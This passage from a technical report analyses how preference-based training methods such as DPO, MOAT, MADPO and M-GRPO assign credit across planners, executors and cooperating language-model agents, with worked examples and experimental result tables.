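The single label can also be wrong for one of the components. In *Bridging the Capability Gap*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe a planner and an executor that had to find how many flats were empty in a building with 15 floors, 8 flats per floor and three-quarters of the flats occupied. The planner's second step, to calculate the number of empty flats, was correct, but the executor multiplied the 120 flats by ¾ and got 90, the number of occupied ones. The planner had also added a third step that repeated the second, and the executor doubled the result to 180. The correct answer is 30. A label on the final answer would penalise the planner's correct second step along with the two arithmetic mistakes.

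In SysDPO-Direct, this happens whenever a good plan fails in execution and a worse plan succeeds. The good plan is then part of the rejected run, so the gradient lowers the plan's probability. Suppose the executor succeeds with a good plan 80% of the time and with a poor one 40% of the time. If each plan runs once, only the good plan succeeds in $0.8 \times 0.6 = 48\%$ of pairs, and only the poor plan succeeds in $0.4 \times 0.2 = 8\%$. The good plan is therefore rejected in a seventh of the pairs with a clear winner. Its probability still rises over many pairs, because it is preferred six times as often as it is rejected.

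Averaging doesn't help when the executor consistently fails at good plans. Suppose the good plan requires a tool that the executor uses badly, so it succeeds only 5% of the time, while the poor plan succeeds 20% of the time. The good plan then loses 83% of the decided pairs, and the planner learns to avoid it. Avoiding it is sensible with the current executor, but if a later update enables the executor to use the tool well, all the old labels against the plan become wrong, even though no user's preference has changed. The feedback stream therefore needs to record which version of each component produced each run.

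The executor has the same problem. If it carries out a bad plan faithfully and the result loses, the update makes faithful execution of that plan less likely.

Single-model DPO has a smaller version of this problem, because a log-ratio is a sum over tokens and the label doesn't show which tokens mattered. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, says that DPO assigns credit to tokens only implicitly and that online DPO does the same. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) adds that roles, messages and the decision to start another agent may also deserve credit. It finds little research on assigning credit to messages or to the component that coordinates the others.

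### Changing one output at a time

A cleaner comparison changes one component's output and keeps the rest of the system fixed. *Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) uses such comparisons to train a separate reward function for each component. It runs the system up to the component, samples two outputs from it, and runs the later components several times with each. The output with the higher average final score is labelled as preferred. In the example with success rates of 80% and 40%, five runs per plan would cut wrong labels from 14% of decided pairs to about 5%, but would require ten executions per pair instead of two.

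Wu and colleagues use these comparisons to train reward functions, which then guide reinforcement learning, prompt changes or the choice of model. They report improvements over strong baselines on all five systems tested, with an average relative gain of 11.92%. The same comparisons would work as DPO pairs, because both outputs respond to the same input. Each component could then have its own margin and weight. The labels go out of date when a later component changes, so Wu and colleagues collect a small new batch after each update.

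*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses a related comparison for reinforcement learning. It estimates how much the joint result would change if one agent's contribution were missing and the others stayed the same. This distinguishes a useful contribution from an irrelevant one, which a shared final reward can't do.

### Updating components in turn

Another way to separate the credit is to train one component while the others stay fixed, then switch. MOAT, the method of Zhu and colleagues, alternates between a planner and an executor that turns the plan into tool calls. Both first learn the basics from example solutions. Each round then has four steps:

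1. The planner writes 15 plans for each task.
2. For each plan, the method measures the executor's perplexity on the known correct tool calls. Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability per token (a geometric mean), so a perplexity of 2 means an average of ½. Lower is better.
3. The plan with the lowest perplexity becomes the chosen response and the one with the highest becomes the rejected response. DPO trains the planner on these pairs.
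4. The executor writes tool calls for the sampled plans. A larger model with access to the correct solution fixes the wrong ones, and the executor learns from the results by ordinary fine-tuning.

The planner trains with iterative DPO on its own fresh plans. The perplexity score also removes luck from the label, because it measures how probable the right actions are instead of whether one attempt succeeded. But it requires a known solution to every task, which user feedback rarely provides.

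The comparison below is with Lumos, which has the same two roles but trains them separately. The scores are averages over three tests whose tasks appeared in training and three whose tasks did not.

| Base model | Seen tasks, Lumos | Seen tasks, MOAT | Unseen tasks, Lumos | Unseen tasks, MOAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.1 | 44.1 | 49.6 | 52.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 | 53.6 |
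| Qwen2.5-14B | 54.3 | 56.8 | 59.1 | 60.4 |

MOAT raised the average scores of all three base models on both kinds of task, by a mean of just under three points on each kind. The gains of 3.1 and 4.4 points in the paper's abstract are for Mistral, which improved the most. Nearly all of the 4.4-point gain comes from one unseen maths test, SVAMP, where accuracy rose from 61.9% to 73.7%. Scores on the other two unseen tests rose by a point or less.

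The planner's DPO stage improved results more than executor training did. On two web-browsing tests with Llama, the full method averaged 46.8, compared with 44.2 without DPO for the planner and 46.2 without executor training. Training the executor on its own uncorrected tool calls gave 45.8, slightly worse than not training it at all. The third round added little to the gain from the first two.

### Whether a DPO step can lower the reward

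Zhu and colleagues claim that MOAT's expected reward can never fall. They argue that a DPO step on the planner can't lower it while the executor is fixed, and that fine-tuning the executor can't lower it while the planner is fixed. Since reward has an upper limit, the sequence of expected rewards must converge.

The claim about DPO is false in general. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a counterexample with three responses, whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. At the start $\theta = 0$, so each response has probability one third and the average reward is 2.

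Suppose nearly all the preference pairs compare the responses with rewards 2 and 1. A Bradley-Terry judge prefers the better one 73% of the time, which implies a margin of 1. The policy's margin on such a pair is $\beta\theta$, so with $\beta = 1$ DPO sets $\theta$ to about 1.

| Response | Reward | Probability before | Probability after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 33.3% | 66.5% |
| B | 3 | 33.3% | 9.0% |
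| C | 1 | 33.3% | 24.5% |
| Average reward | | 2.00 | 1.85 |

The labels are correct on average and DPO has fully minimised its loss, yet the average reward has dropped. Raising A's probability relative to C forces B's down, because the policy can't adjust them independently. A language model has far more parameters than this policy, but also far more possible responses, so it faces similar constraints.

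Maximising the original reward-and-KL objective would avoid this problem. The starting policy has a KL divergence of 0, so a policy that scores at least as well on the objective must have at least as high an average reward. DPO reaches the same solution only if the model can represent it and the pairs contain enough information. MOAT's argument holds if both conditions are met and the preferences come from the true reward.

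The example depends on unbalanced pairs. If all three comparisons were equally common, as with fresh samples from the starting policy, $\theta$ would move the other way and the reward would rise. MOAT's pairs contrast the best and worst of 15 plans, which makes this failure less likely. Likelihood displacement can still lower the reward. Suppose the chosen plan has reward 1 and probability 20%, the rejected plan has reward 0 and probability 20%, and the remaining plans have an average reward of 0.2. If an update lowers the chosen plan's probability to 10% and the rejected plan's to 1%, the DPO loss falls, but the average reward also falls, from 0.32 to 0.28.

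MOAT's proof has other gaps. It treats lower perplexity as equivalent to higher reward, but the two are only correlated, so lowering perplexity may not raise reward. With Mistral, perplexity on question answering fell only from 1.41 to 1.40, while accuracy on StrategyQA rose by almost seven points. In maths, perplexity fell by 27%, but accuracy on GSM8K rose by less than two points. The executor also trains on plans that the planner generated before its latest update, so it isn't fine-tuned on the plans it will receive.

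Even if every step improved the reward, the system could converge to a state that is not its best. Suppose a planner can write plans in format A or B, and the executor can read A or B. The system succeeds 60% of the time if both use A, 90% if both use B, and 10% if they differ. A system that starts with both using A will stay there, because changing either component alone lowers the success rate to 10%. Joint training can in principle switch both to B at once.

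A developer who wants a guarantee that updates won't make the system worse has to test them. Wu and colleagues accept a new version of a component only if the whole system scores higher on a small validation set. This keeps the validation score from falling, but because the set is small, some harmful updates will still pass by chance.

### Freezing all but one component

The simplest arrangement trains one component and freezes the others permanently. A frozen component is identical to its reference, so its log-ratio is 0 and SysDPO's loss becomes ordinary DPO on the component being trained. If that component is the planner, its labels also stay valid for longer because the executor doesn't change, but one unlucky execution can still make a good plan lose the comparison.

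Qiao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Intelligence Agent*, used this arrangement for a research assistant that searches the web, but trained it with GRPO rather than DPO. They first trained the executor with the planner frozen, then the planner with the executor frozen. During use, they updated only the planner on new questions, to keep execution stable and save computation.

Continued learning raised average accuracy from 51.0% to 53.6% on seven tests with images and from 50.3% to 53.5% on four text-only tests. In these runs, a judge with access to the correct answers supplied the reward after each batch, something real users could seldom do. A version that used language-model reviewers instead improved from 59.6% to 61.7% on four tests over three passes, but it saw the same questions in each pass.

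Qiao and colleagues also found that the planner's reward rose more slowly than the executor's during initial training. They attribute this to indirect feedback, since a plan affects the score only through what the executor does with it. They did not test updating both components during use, so their results don't show that freezing is better. In the SysDPO experiments, joint training scored higher than freezing either model, but in the system with two language models the difference could be due to chance.

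The executor has to stay frozen when it is a commercial model whose weights the developer can't change. Adding a trained planner and a memory of past searches raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 8.9 points on LiveVQA, a test about images, and by 6.4 points on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained less than two points on each. These gains are over the same models without a planner or memory, so only part of the improvement comes from training.

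When a developer can train either the planner or the executor, a simple test can help them choose. People write good plans for a hundred tasks that the system failed, and the executor tries to carry them out. If the executor now succeeds on most of the tasks, the planner is the better one to update. If it still fails, further planner training will mostly teach the planner to avoid good plans that the executor can't carry out.

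## Training interacting agents on their own joint attempts

When several agents learn together, each has to adapt to partners that are also changing, a problem known as non-stationarity. The agents here are language models that each write part of a shared result, such as a planner and an executor. Freezing the executor while the planner trains gives the planner a fixed partner to adapt to.

### When the partner is learning too

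Suppose a user asks for the weather in Paris and Rome, and two agents that can't communicate each make one call to a weather service. The result is right only if they pick different cities. If agent B picks Paris 70% of the time, agent A should pick Rome, which succeeds 70% of the time. If an update then makes B pick Paris only 30% of the time, A should switch to Paris.

An old preference pair can therefore do more harm here than in single-model training, where it mostly stops being useful. For example, a stored pair might have A picking Rome and B picking Paris in the chosen attempt, and both picking Paris in the rejected one. The label stays correct, because covering both cities always beats covering Paris twice. But B made the same choice in both attempts, so B's log-ratios cancel and the pair only trains A to pick Rome. If B has since switched to Rome, the pair trains A to duplicate B's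 choice.

Simultaneous updates can also make both agents swap one mistake for another. If each picks Paris 90% of the time, they cover both cities in 18% of attempts. Each learns that Rome would have been better, but if both switch to picking Rome 90% of the time, they still succeed in only 18%. If they stop at an even split, they succeed half the time. Both choices then succeed equally often for each agent, so the average update is zero, although a fixed division of labour would succeed every time. Only chance differences between samples can start moving the agents towards such a division.

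Pairs also go out of date faster with several agents. If each agent's probability of writing its part of an old attempt has halved, the probability of the whole attempt has fallen to a quarter with two agents and an eighth with three. When agents write independently, their KL divergences add up, so if two agents each change as much as a single model would, their joint policy diverges from the one that produced the old attempts twice as fast.

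The number of possible joint behaviours also multiplies. If a good solution needs an unusual move from both agents, and each independently makes that move 10% of the time, they make it together in 1% of attempts. A batch of 40 attempts then has a 33% chance of including at least one example, compared with 98.5% if the solution needed the move from only one agent.

### How MADPO works

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, propose multi-agent DPO (MADPO), which trains agents on attempts they make together. Each round goes as follows:

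1. The agents attempt a task together, each working from its own prompt.
2. A comparator makes another attempt at the same task. In the first round this is the same set of agents. Later it can be an older checkpoint, a different model or, by default, a copy of the current agents.
3. A judge picks the better joint result. The method drops ties and continues until it has 20 pairs.
4. It keeps the four pairs whose winning attempts scored highest.
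5. It trains on these and on pairs kept from earlier rounds, with a fixed reference model and $\beta = 0.1$. Each agent updates its own weights.

In this report's terms, MADPO is iterative DPO. Its loss sums the agents' log-ratios, as SysDPO's does, but its preference pairs come from the system being trained, and neither agent sees the other's output.

The buffer of old pairs multiplies each pair's weight by a decay factor $\lambda$ for every round of age, and Liu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.2. In the fourth round, about 80% of the weight is on the newest pairs, 16% on the previous round's and 4% on everything older.

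The derivation assumes that the agents can represent any distribution over joint attempts, which separate agents can't do. In the weather example, they can't alternate at random between "A takes Paris, B takes Rome" and the reverse, because without communication they would sometimes choose the same city. They can still reach a perfect score by settling on one arrangement.

The experiments used two agents on each of four tasks.

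| Task | Agents | Division of work | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | Qwen3, 1.7B | Short summary; detailed summary | 250 |
| Coding | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | Helper function; main function | 16 |
| Function calling | Qwen3, 4B | Not assigned | 40 |
| Travel planning | Qwen3, 4B | Route, transport and lodging; meals and sights | 22 |

All the labels came from exact scoring rules, so no person judged a pair. The rule for summaries checks the lengths of the two texts, how many different words each uses, how much vocabulary they share and whether they contain linking words. It never compares them with the post, so two summaries of a different story could get full marks if they met these criteria. The other rules check more substantial properties, such as whether code passes its tests.

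Step 4 also needs those scores. A person can say which of two itineraries is better, but that comparison doesn't identify the best four of 20 winning itineraries. Liu and colleagues suggest using a learned reward model when exact scores are unavailable.

### Collecting pairs in advance or in rounds

To test whether fresh pairs help, Liu and colleagues collected 80 pairs either all at once from the starting agents or in four rounds of 20. Because both versions kept 16 pairs for training, this is a fairer test than the single-model comparison by Kim and colleagues, whose on-policy runs saw more distinct pairs. The table gives, as percentages, the summary score, the share of code tests passed, the share of correct function calls and the share of travel plans without a common-sense error.

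| Training | Summaries | Coding | Function calling | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained pair of agents | 22.9 | 50.0 | 12.8 | 66.2 |
| MADPO, pairs collected in advance | 87.1 | 23.0 | 3.1 | 46.8 |
| MADPO, four rounds, equal weights | 88.7 | 58.5 | 15.3 | 43.2 |
| MADPO, four rounds, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 |

Collecting pairs in rounds worked much better than using fixed pairs in coding and function calling, mostly because the fixed pairs worked so badly. The untrained agents had a coding pass rate of 50.0%, which fell to 23.0% after training on fixed pairs and rose to 58.5% after training on fresh ones. That 8.5-point gain amounts to between one and two of the 16 test problems. In function calling, the gain over the untrained agents was 2.5 points, or one request in 40.

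In the coding task, training on fixed pairs ended with one agent doing all the work and the other idle, however many pairs Liu and colleagues collected. They attribute this to the starting models, which rarely cooperated, so the fixed data contained few examples of cooperation. The weather example suggests the same explanation, since a rare joint behaviour needs many more samples to appear even once.

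In travel planning, by contrast, every version of MADPO made the untrained agents worse. Fresh pairs hurt performance slightly more than fixed ones, though the difference between 46.8% and 43.2% is less than one trip in 22. Training collapsed partway through these runs, so later rounds compared poor plans with other poor plans. The older pairs were therefore better, and weighting recent pairs more heavily was a disadvantage.

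We don't know what caused the collapse. One possible cause is likelihood displacement, since two attempts by the same agents tend to be similar, but checking this would require measuring the log-ratios of the chosen attempts. Another is the scoring rule, which gives partial credit for many features of an itinerary. The test requires a plan with no common-sense errors, so a plan can win its comparison and still fail the test.

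### Separate agents, a coordinator and a reward model

MADPO can also train a coordinator, a single model with roughly as many parameters as the two agents together, which sees all the information and writes both parts of the result. Liu and colleagues also tested a multi-agent version of RLHF, which trains against a reward model using groups of four new attempts per task. They ran each main comparison five times.

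| System | Summaries | Coding | Function calling | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single larger model, untrained | 30.3 | 56.3 | 47.5 | 71.3 |
| Single larger model, ordinary DPO | 88.0 | 44.2 | 49.2 | 59.8 |
| Separate agents, MADPO | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 |
| Separate agents, reward model | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 |
| Coordinator, MADPO | 87.4 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 73.6 |
| Coordinator, reward model | 92.0 | 64.4 | 38.5 | 76.4 |

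For separate agents, the reward-model version did better on every task except summaries, with by far its largest lead in travel planning. One likely reason is that it learns from many new joint attempts, which the reward model can score without further labels, while MADPO learns only from the few pairs it keeps. For the coordinator, each version did better on two tasks. The results for separate agents are therefore the main support for the paper's broader claim that the reward-model version is usually better.

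MADPO needs less compute. On travel planning with separate agents, it took 11 hours on one GPU, while the reward-model version took 15 hours on two GPUs of the same kind.

The comparison with the untrained single model matters more to a developer deciding whether to use several agents. The single model planned 71.3% of trips without a common-sense error, while the separate agents planned 41.5% after MADPO. None of the separate agents' plans also met the budget and the traveller's other requirements, compared with 9.6% for the single model. In coding, the separate agents led by 2.5 points, which amounts to less than half a problem.

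The coordinator did better, but it has no partner, so its results reflect iterative DPO on one model. MADPO improved on the untrained model by only 0.8 points in function calling and 2.3 in travel planning. Ordinary DPO lowered the single model's travel planning score by 11.5 points, so a second agent can't be the only reason DPO did badly on this task.

The scoring rules already give exact scores, so a developer with these tasks could skip preferences and use the scores as rewards. A multi-agent version of GRPO did this with separate agents and reached 93.5% on summaries, 71.3% on coding, 43.8% on function calling and 76.2% on travel planning, beating MADPO on all four. MADPO would be more useful for tasks where people can compare results but nobody can write a scoring rule, but these experiments don't cover such tasks.

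### Why a stronger comparator can hurt

In the experiments, a stronger comparator often made the separate agents worse, even though it should provide better attempts to learn from. The table shows the agents' results after MADPO with different comparators.

| Comparator | Summaries | Coding | Function calling | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same size as the agents | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 |
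| Twice the size | 61.3 | 49.2 | 3.8 | 43.2 |
| Four times the size | 71.8 | 49.8 | 21.9 | 46.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.6 | 65.7 | 22.7 | 47.4 |
| Coordinator with all the information | 74.9 | 16.5 | 11.1 | 40.6 |

Liu and colleagues explain the losses by a gap in ability: the larger model wins with text that the smaller agents can't produce. The DPO loss can hide this problem because it depends on relative changes in probability. If training raises the agents' log-probability for the comparator's attempt from −200 to −190, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin grows by 1, yet the agents will still never write anything like that attempt. Meanwhile, their own attempts keep losing and becoming less probable.

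The coordinator adds an information gap. When one model writes both functions of a program, its main function can call the helper correctly because the model has just written it. A separate agent that copies such a call has to guess what its partner's helper will do. Coding performance fell from 58.8% to 16.5% with this comparator.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger model from another family, helped on every task except summaries when used as the comparator. In coding, it may have supplied examples of cooperation that the agents rarely produced themselves, and in travel planning, usable plans after the agents' own had deteriorated. A strong comparator can therefore be worth trying when the agents' own attempts contain little worth learning. Otherwise, the current agents are a safer choice. Among comparators that worked separately, more recent checkpoints gave better results than older ones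 on every task except travel planning.

### A partner that changes the agent's action

*Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2025) argues that DPO has a more basic flaw in group work because it trains an agent as if its suggestions took effect directly. A suggestion affects the result only through what the agent's partners do with it, and they may misread, change or ignore it.

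Their example is the Wason card task. A group sees the cards D, A, 4 and 7 and has to name the fewest cards it must turn over to test the rule that every vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is A and 7. An agent correctly suggests turning over the 7 but doesn't mention leaving the 4 alone, so the group turns over A, 7 and 4 and gets the answer wrong.

The formal version uses a Markov decision process, the standard model of a sequence of decisions in which actions lead to rewards and new situations. If the agent proposes $a'$ in situation $s$ and the collaborator, $\pi_C$, turns it into $a$, the probability of what actually happens is

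$$\dot\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\,\pi_C(a \mid s, a')$$

Nath and colleagues prove that a policy trained with DPO is optimal for the version of the task that lacks this change. They point out in the proof that $\pi_C$ does not appear in the DPO loss.

Preference labels reflect how collaborators behave if the judge compares results after they have responded, but may not if the judge compares the proposals themselves. Suppose a short hint leads to the right answer 90% of the time when collaborators follow it, but they follow it only half the time and otherwise fail, so it succeeds 45% of the time. A longer hint works 85% of the time when followed, and collaborators follow it 80% of the time, so it succeeds 68% of the time. A judge who assumes that collaborators will follow either hint prefers the short one. If the judge sees only the results, the long hint wins 72% of the comparisons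 in which exactly one hint succeeds.

DPO can learn this second preference without any model of the collaborator. When results are either right or wrong and the developer drops ties, the odds that one proposal beats another are the ratio of their odds of success. This is the Bradley-Terry model, with the log-odds of success as the reward. Sampling pairs with the partner present therefore answers the objection as long as the partner doesn't change. If the partner later learns to follow short hints reliably, the developer needs new labels. In a long conversation, the judge also has to see the eventual result, because a reply that looks helpful now may cause trouble several turns later.

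The study's training data already included part of this correction. GPT-4o played the group, replied to every candidate suggestion and scored each suggestion from 1 to 10 by its effect on progress. The highest- and lowest-scoring suggestions became a preference pair. These scores take into account the partner's immediate reply, but not the final answer.

### What the collaboration experiments found

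Nath and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to interrupt a group and encourage it to reconsider its reasoning. They compared offline DPO with several other methods, including the Frictional Agent Alignment Framework (FAAF) from the same laboratory. FAAF trains the agent on pairs both with and without a description of the group's current disagreement. In the tests, separate copies of GPT-4o-mini played the group members in 50 conversations of ten turns each. They responded normally in one condition, and in the other they were instructed to acknowledge the agent's suggestions but not act on them.

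The table gives results for the card task. The partial score gives credit for each kind of card the group handles correctly.

| Training | Exact answer, normal | Exact answer, ignored | Partial score, normal | Partial score, ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 35.5% | 28.3% | 80.6% | 70.2% |
| PPO | 40.9% | 38.2% | 76.7% | 76.3% |
| IPO | 35.2% | 39.1% | 82.5% | 77.4% |
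| DPO | 41.8% | 42.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |
| FAAF | 48.5% | 52.6% | 85.1% | 84.4% |

FAAF had the best scores, but the results give little support to the theorem. If DPO failed because it overlooks what partners do with its suggestions, it should do much worse when they ignore them. When they did, its partial score fell by 3.7 points, but its exact score rose slightly. In a second task, in which groups worked out the weights of coloured blocks, the share of false statements the group agreed on fell from 16.6% to 8.4% when the group ignored the DPO agent. The results don't include a group without an agent, so it is unclear how much the suggestions helped.

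FAAF's loss doesn't contain the collaborator's behaviour either, so by the reasoning behind the theorem, it should have the same flaw as DPO. Its advantage must come from something else, such as the extra term or the different shape of the loss.

FAAF's lead over DPO is uncertain. The reported standard errors are about one point, which is consistent with treating each turn as an independent trial. If the 50 conversations are treated as the independent units instead, the standard error of a 42% success rate is about seven points, roughly as large as FAAF's lead in the normal condition.

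Nath and colleagues still usefully point out that a developer should test an agent with partners who misunderstand or ignore it, since a judge who reads one suggestion at a time can't tell how a group will respond. Their experiments used only offline DPO, so nobody has tested whether DPO would match FAAF if it trained on fresh pairs sampled with the current partners.

### Training a main agent and a helper with GRPO

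Joint training of agents is more developed in reinforcement learning. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes M-GRPO, which trains two different models as a main agent and a helper. The main agent plans, delegates searches and writes the final answer. The helper searches and reads web pages, then reports back.

Each agent has its own reward. The main agent gets points for a correct answer in the right format. The helper's reward combines the format of its report, the correctness of the main agent's final answer and another language model's rating of how well the helper carried out its subtask. An invalid format brings the whole reward to zero.

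The extra rating partly solves the credit problem from the previous section because it separates a good search in a failed attempt from a useless one. The developer still has to choose how much weight to give the rating. If correctness and the rating counted equally, a perfect search in a failed attempt would score the same as a useless search in a successful one.

The system makes eight attempts at each question. M-GRPO computes advantages separately for the main agent and the helper, dividing by the group's standard deviation as GRPO does. The number of calls to the helper varies between attempts, which makes the batches uneven. Hong and colleagues therefore fix the number of helper calls per attempt at eight, a limit intended to cover about 99% of attempts. They duplicate random calls when there are too few and drop random ones when there are too many. Each call in an attempt with two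 calls therefore has, on average, four times the weight of a call in an attempt with eight.

The two models train on separate servers and share only their rewards through a database. This works because, as in SysDPO, no gradient has to pass between the models. Hong and colleagues report that, on three tests of web research and general assistance, M-GRPO consistently beat both a single agent trained with GRPO and a system whose helper stayed frozen. Qiao and colleagues did not make the second comparison.

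M-GRPO makes new attempts with the current agents throughout training, so an agent is less likely to learn to suit an earlier version of its partner. The partner still changes as it trains, though, and like MOAT, M-GRPO needs a known correct answer for each question.

### When dividing the task saves data

Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, ask when training several specialised agents takes fewer samples than training one general agent. In their model, the agents take turns writing parts of one response, and the total reward is the average of the rewards for each part. If each part's reward depends only on that part, the hardest subtask determines how many samples the system needs. If it also depends on earlier parts, the subtasks' difficulties add up and the advantage of using several agents shrinks.

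A developer can split a task that doesn't divide naturally, but then the separate rewards no longer match the task's real reward. Su and Wu measure this mismatch and show that, if the mismatch is small enough, several agents can still need less data than one.

This may help explain the MADPO results, although the theory covers rewards rather than preference pairs and lets later agents read earlier parts. In function calling, the two agents have to agree on who makes which call without communicating, even though the task looks easy to divide. In travel planning, the right restaurant depends on a route that the other agent chooses. A developer could let the logistics agent write first and give its route to the other agent. The second agent could then plan around a known route instead of guessing it, but some of the speed of working in parallel would be lost.

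### Conditions nobody has tried

Most of these experiments used two agents, but Liu and colleagues tried three on two of their tasks. MADPO lowered the three agents' scores from 17.5% to 15.1% on function calling and from 63.1% to 44.3% on travel planning. The researchers, who kept the amount of preference data the same, suggest that credit becomes harder to assign as agents are added. No results for MADPO exist with four or more agents.

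Real users would add noise that the scoring rules don't have. If 20% of labels were wrong, about three of the 16 kept pairs would have the preference reversed, and with so few pairs, such errors are unlikely to cancel out.

The longest stream in the MADPO experiments lasted four rounds and used one fixed reference model. A moving reference might help agents settle into complementary roles, because training would no longer pull each agent back towards a starting model that had no role. It could also make those roles harder to undo when a developer replaces one of the agents. An experiment could test both effects by running the weather task for a few hundred rounds with each kind of reference, then swapping in a new partner and measuring how long the pair takes to recover.

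Until someone does this, a developer who trains agents together can at least check whether old pairs still apply by taking a sample of them, keeping agent A's two outputs from each pair, and having the current version of B supply the rest of each attempt. If the judge now often prefers the attempt that used to lose, A is learning to work with an outdated version of B, and the developer should collect new joint attempts before training further.
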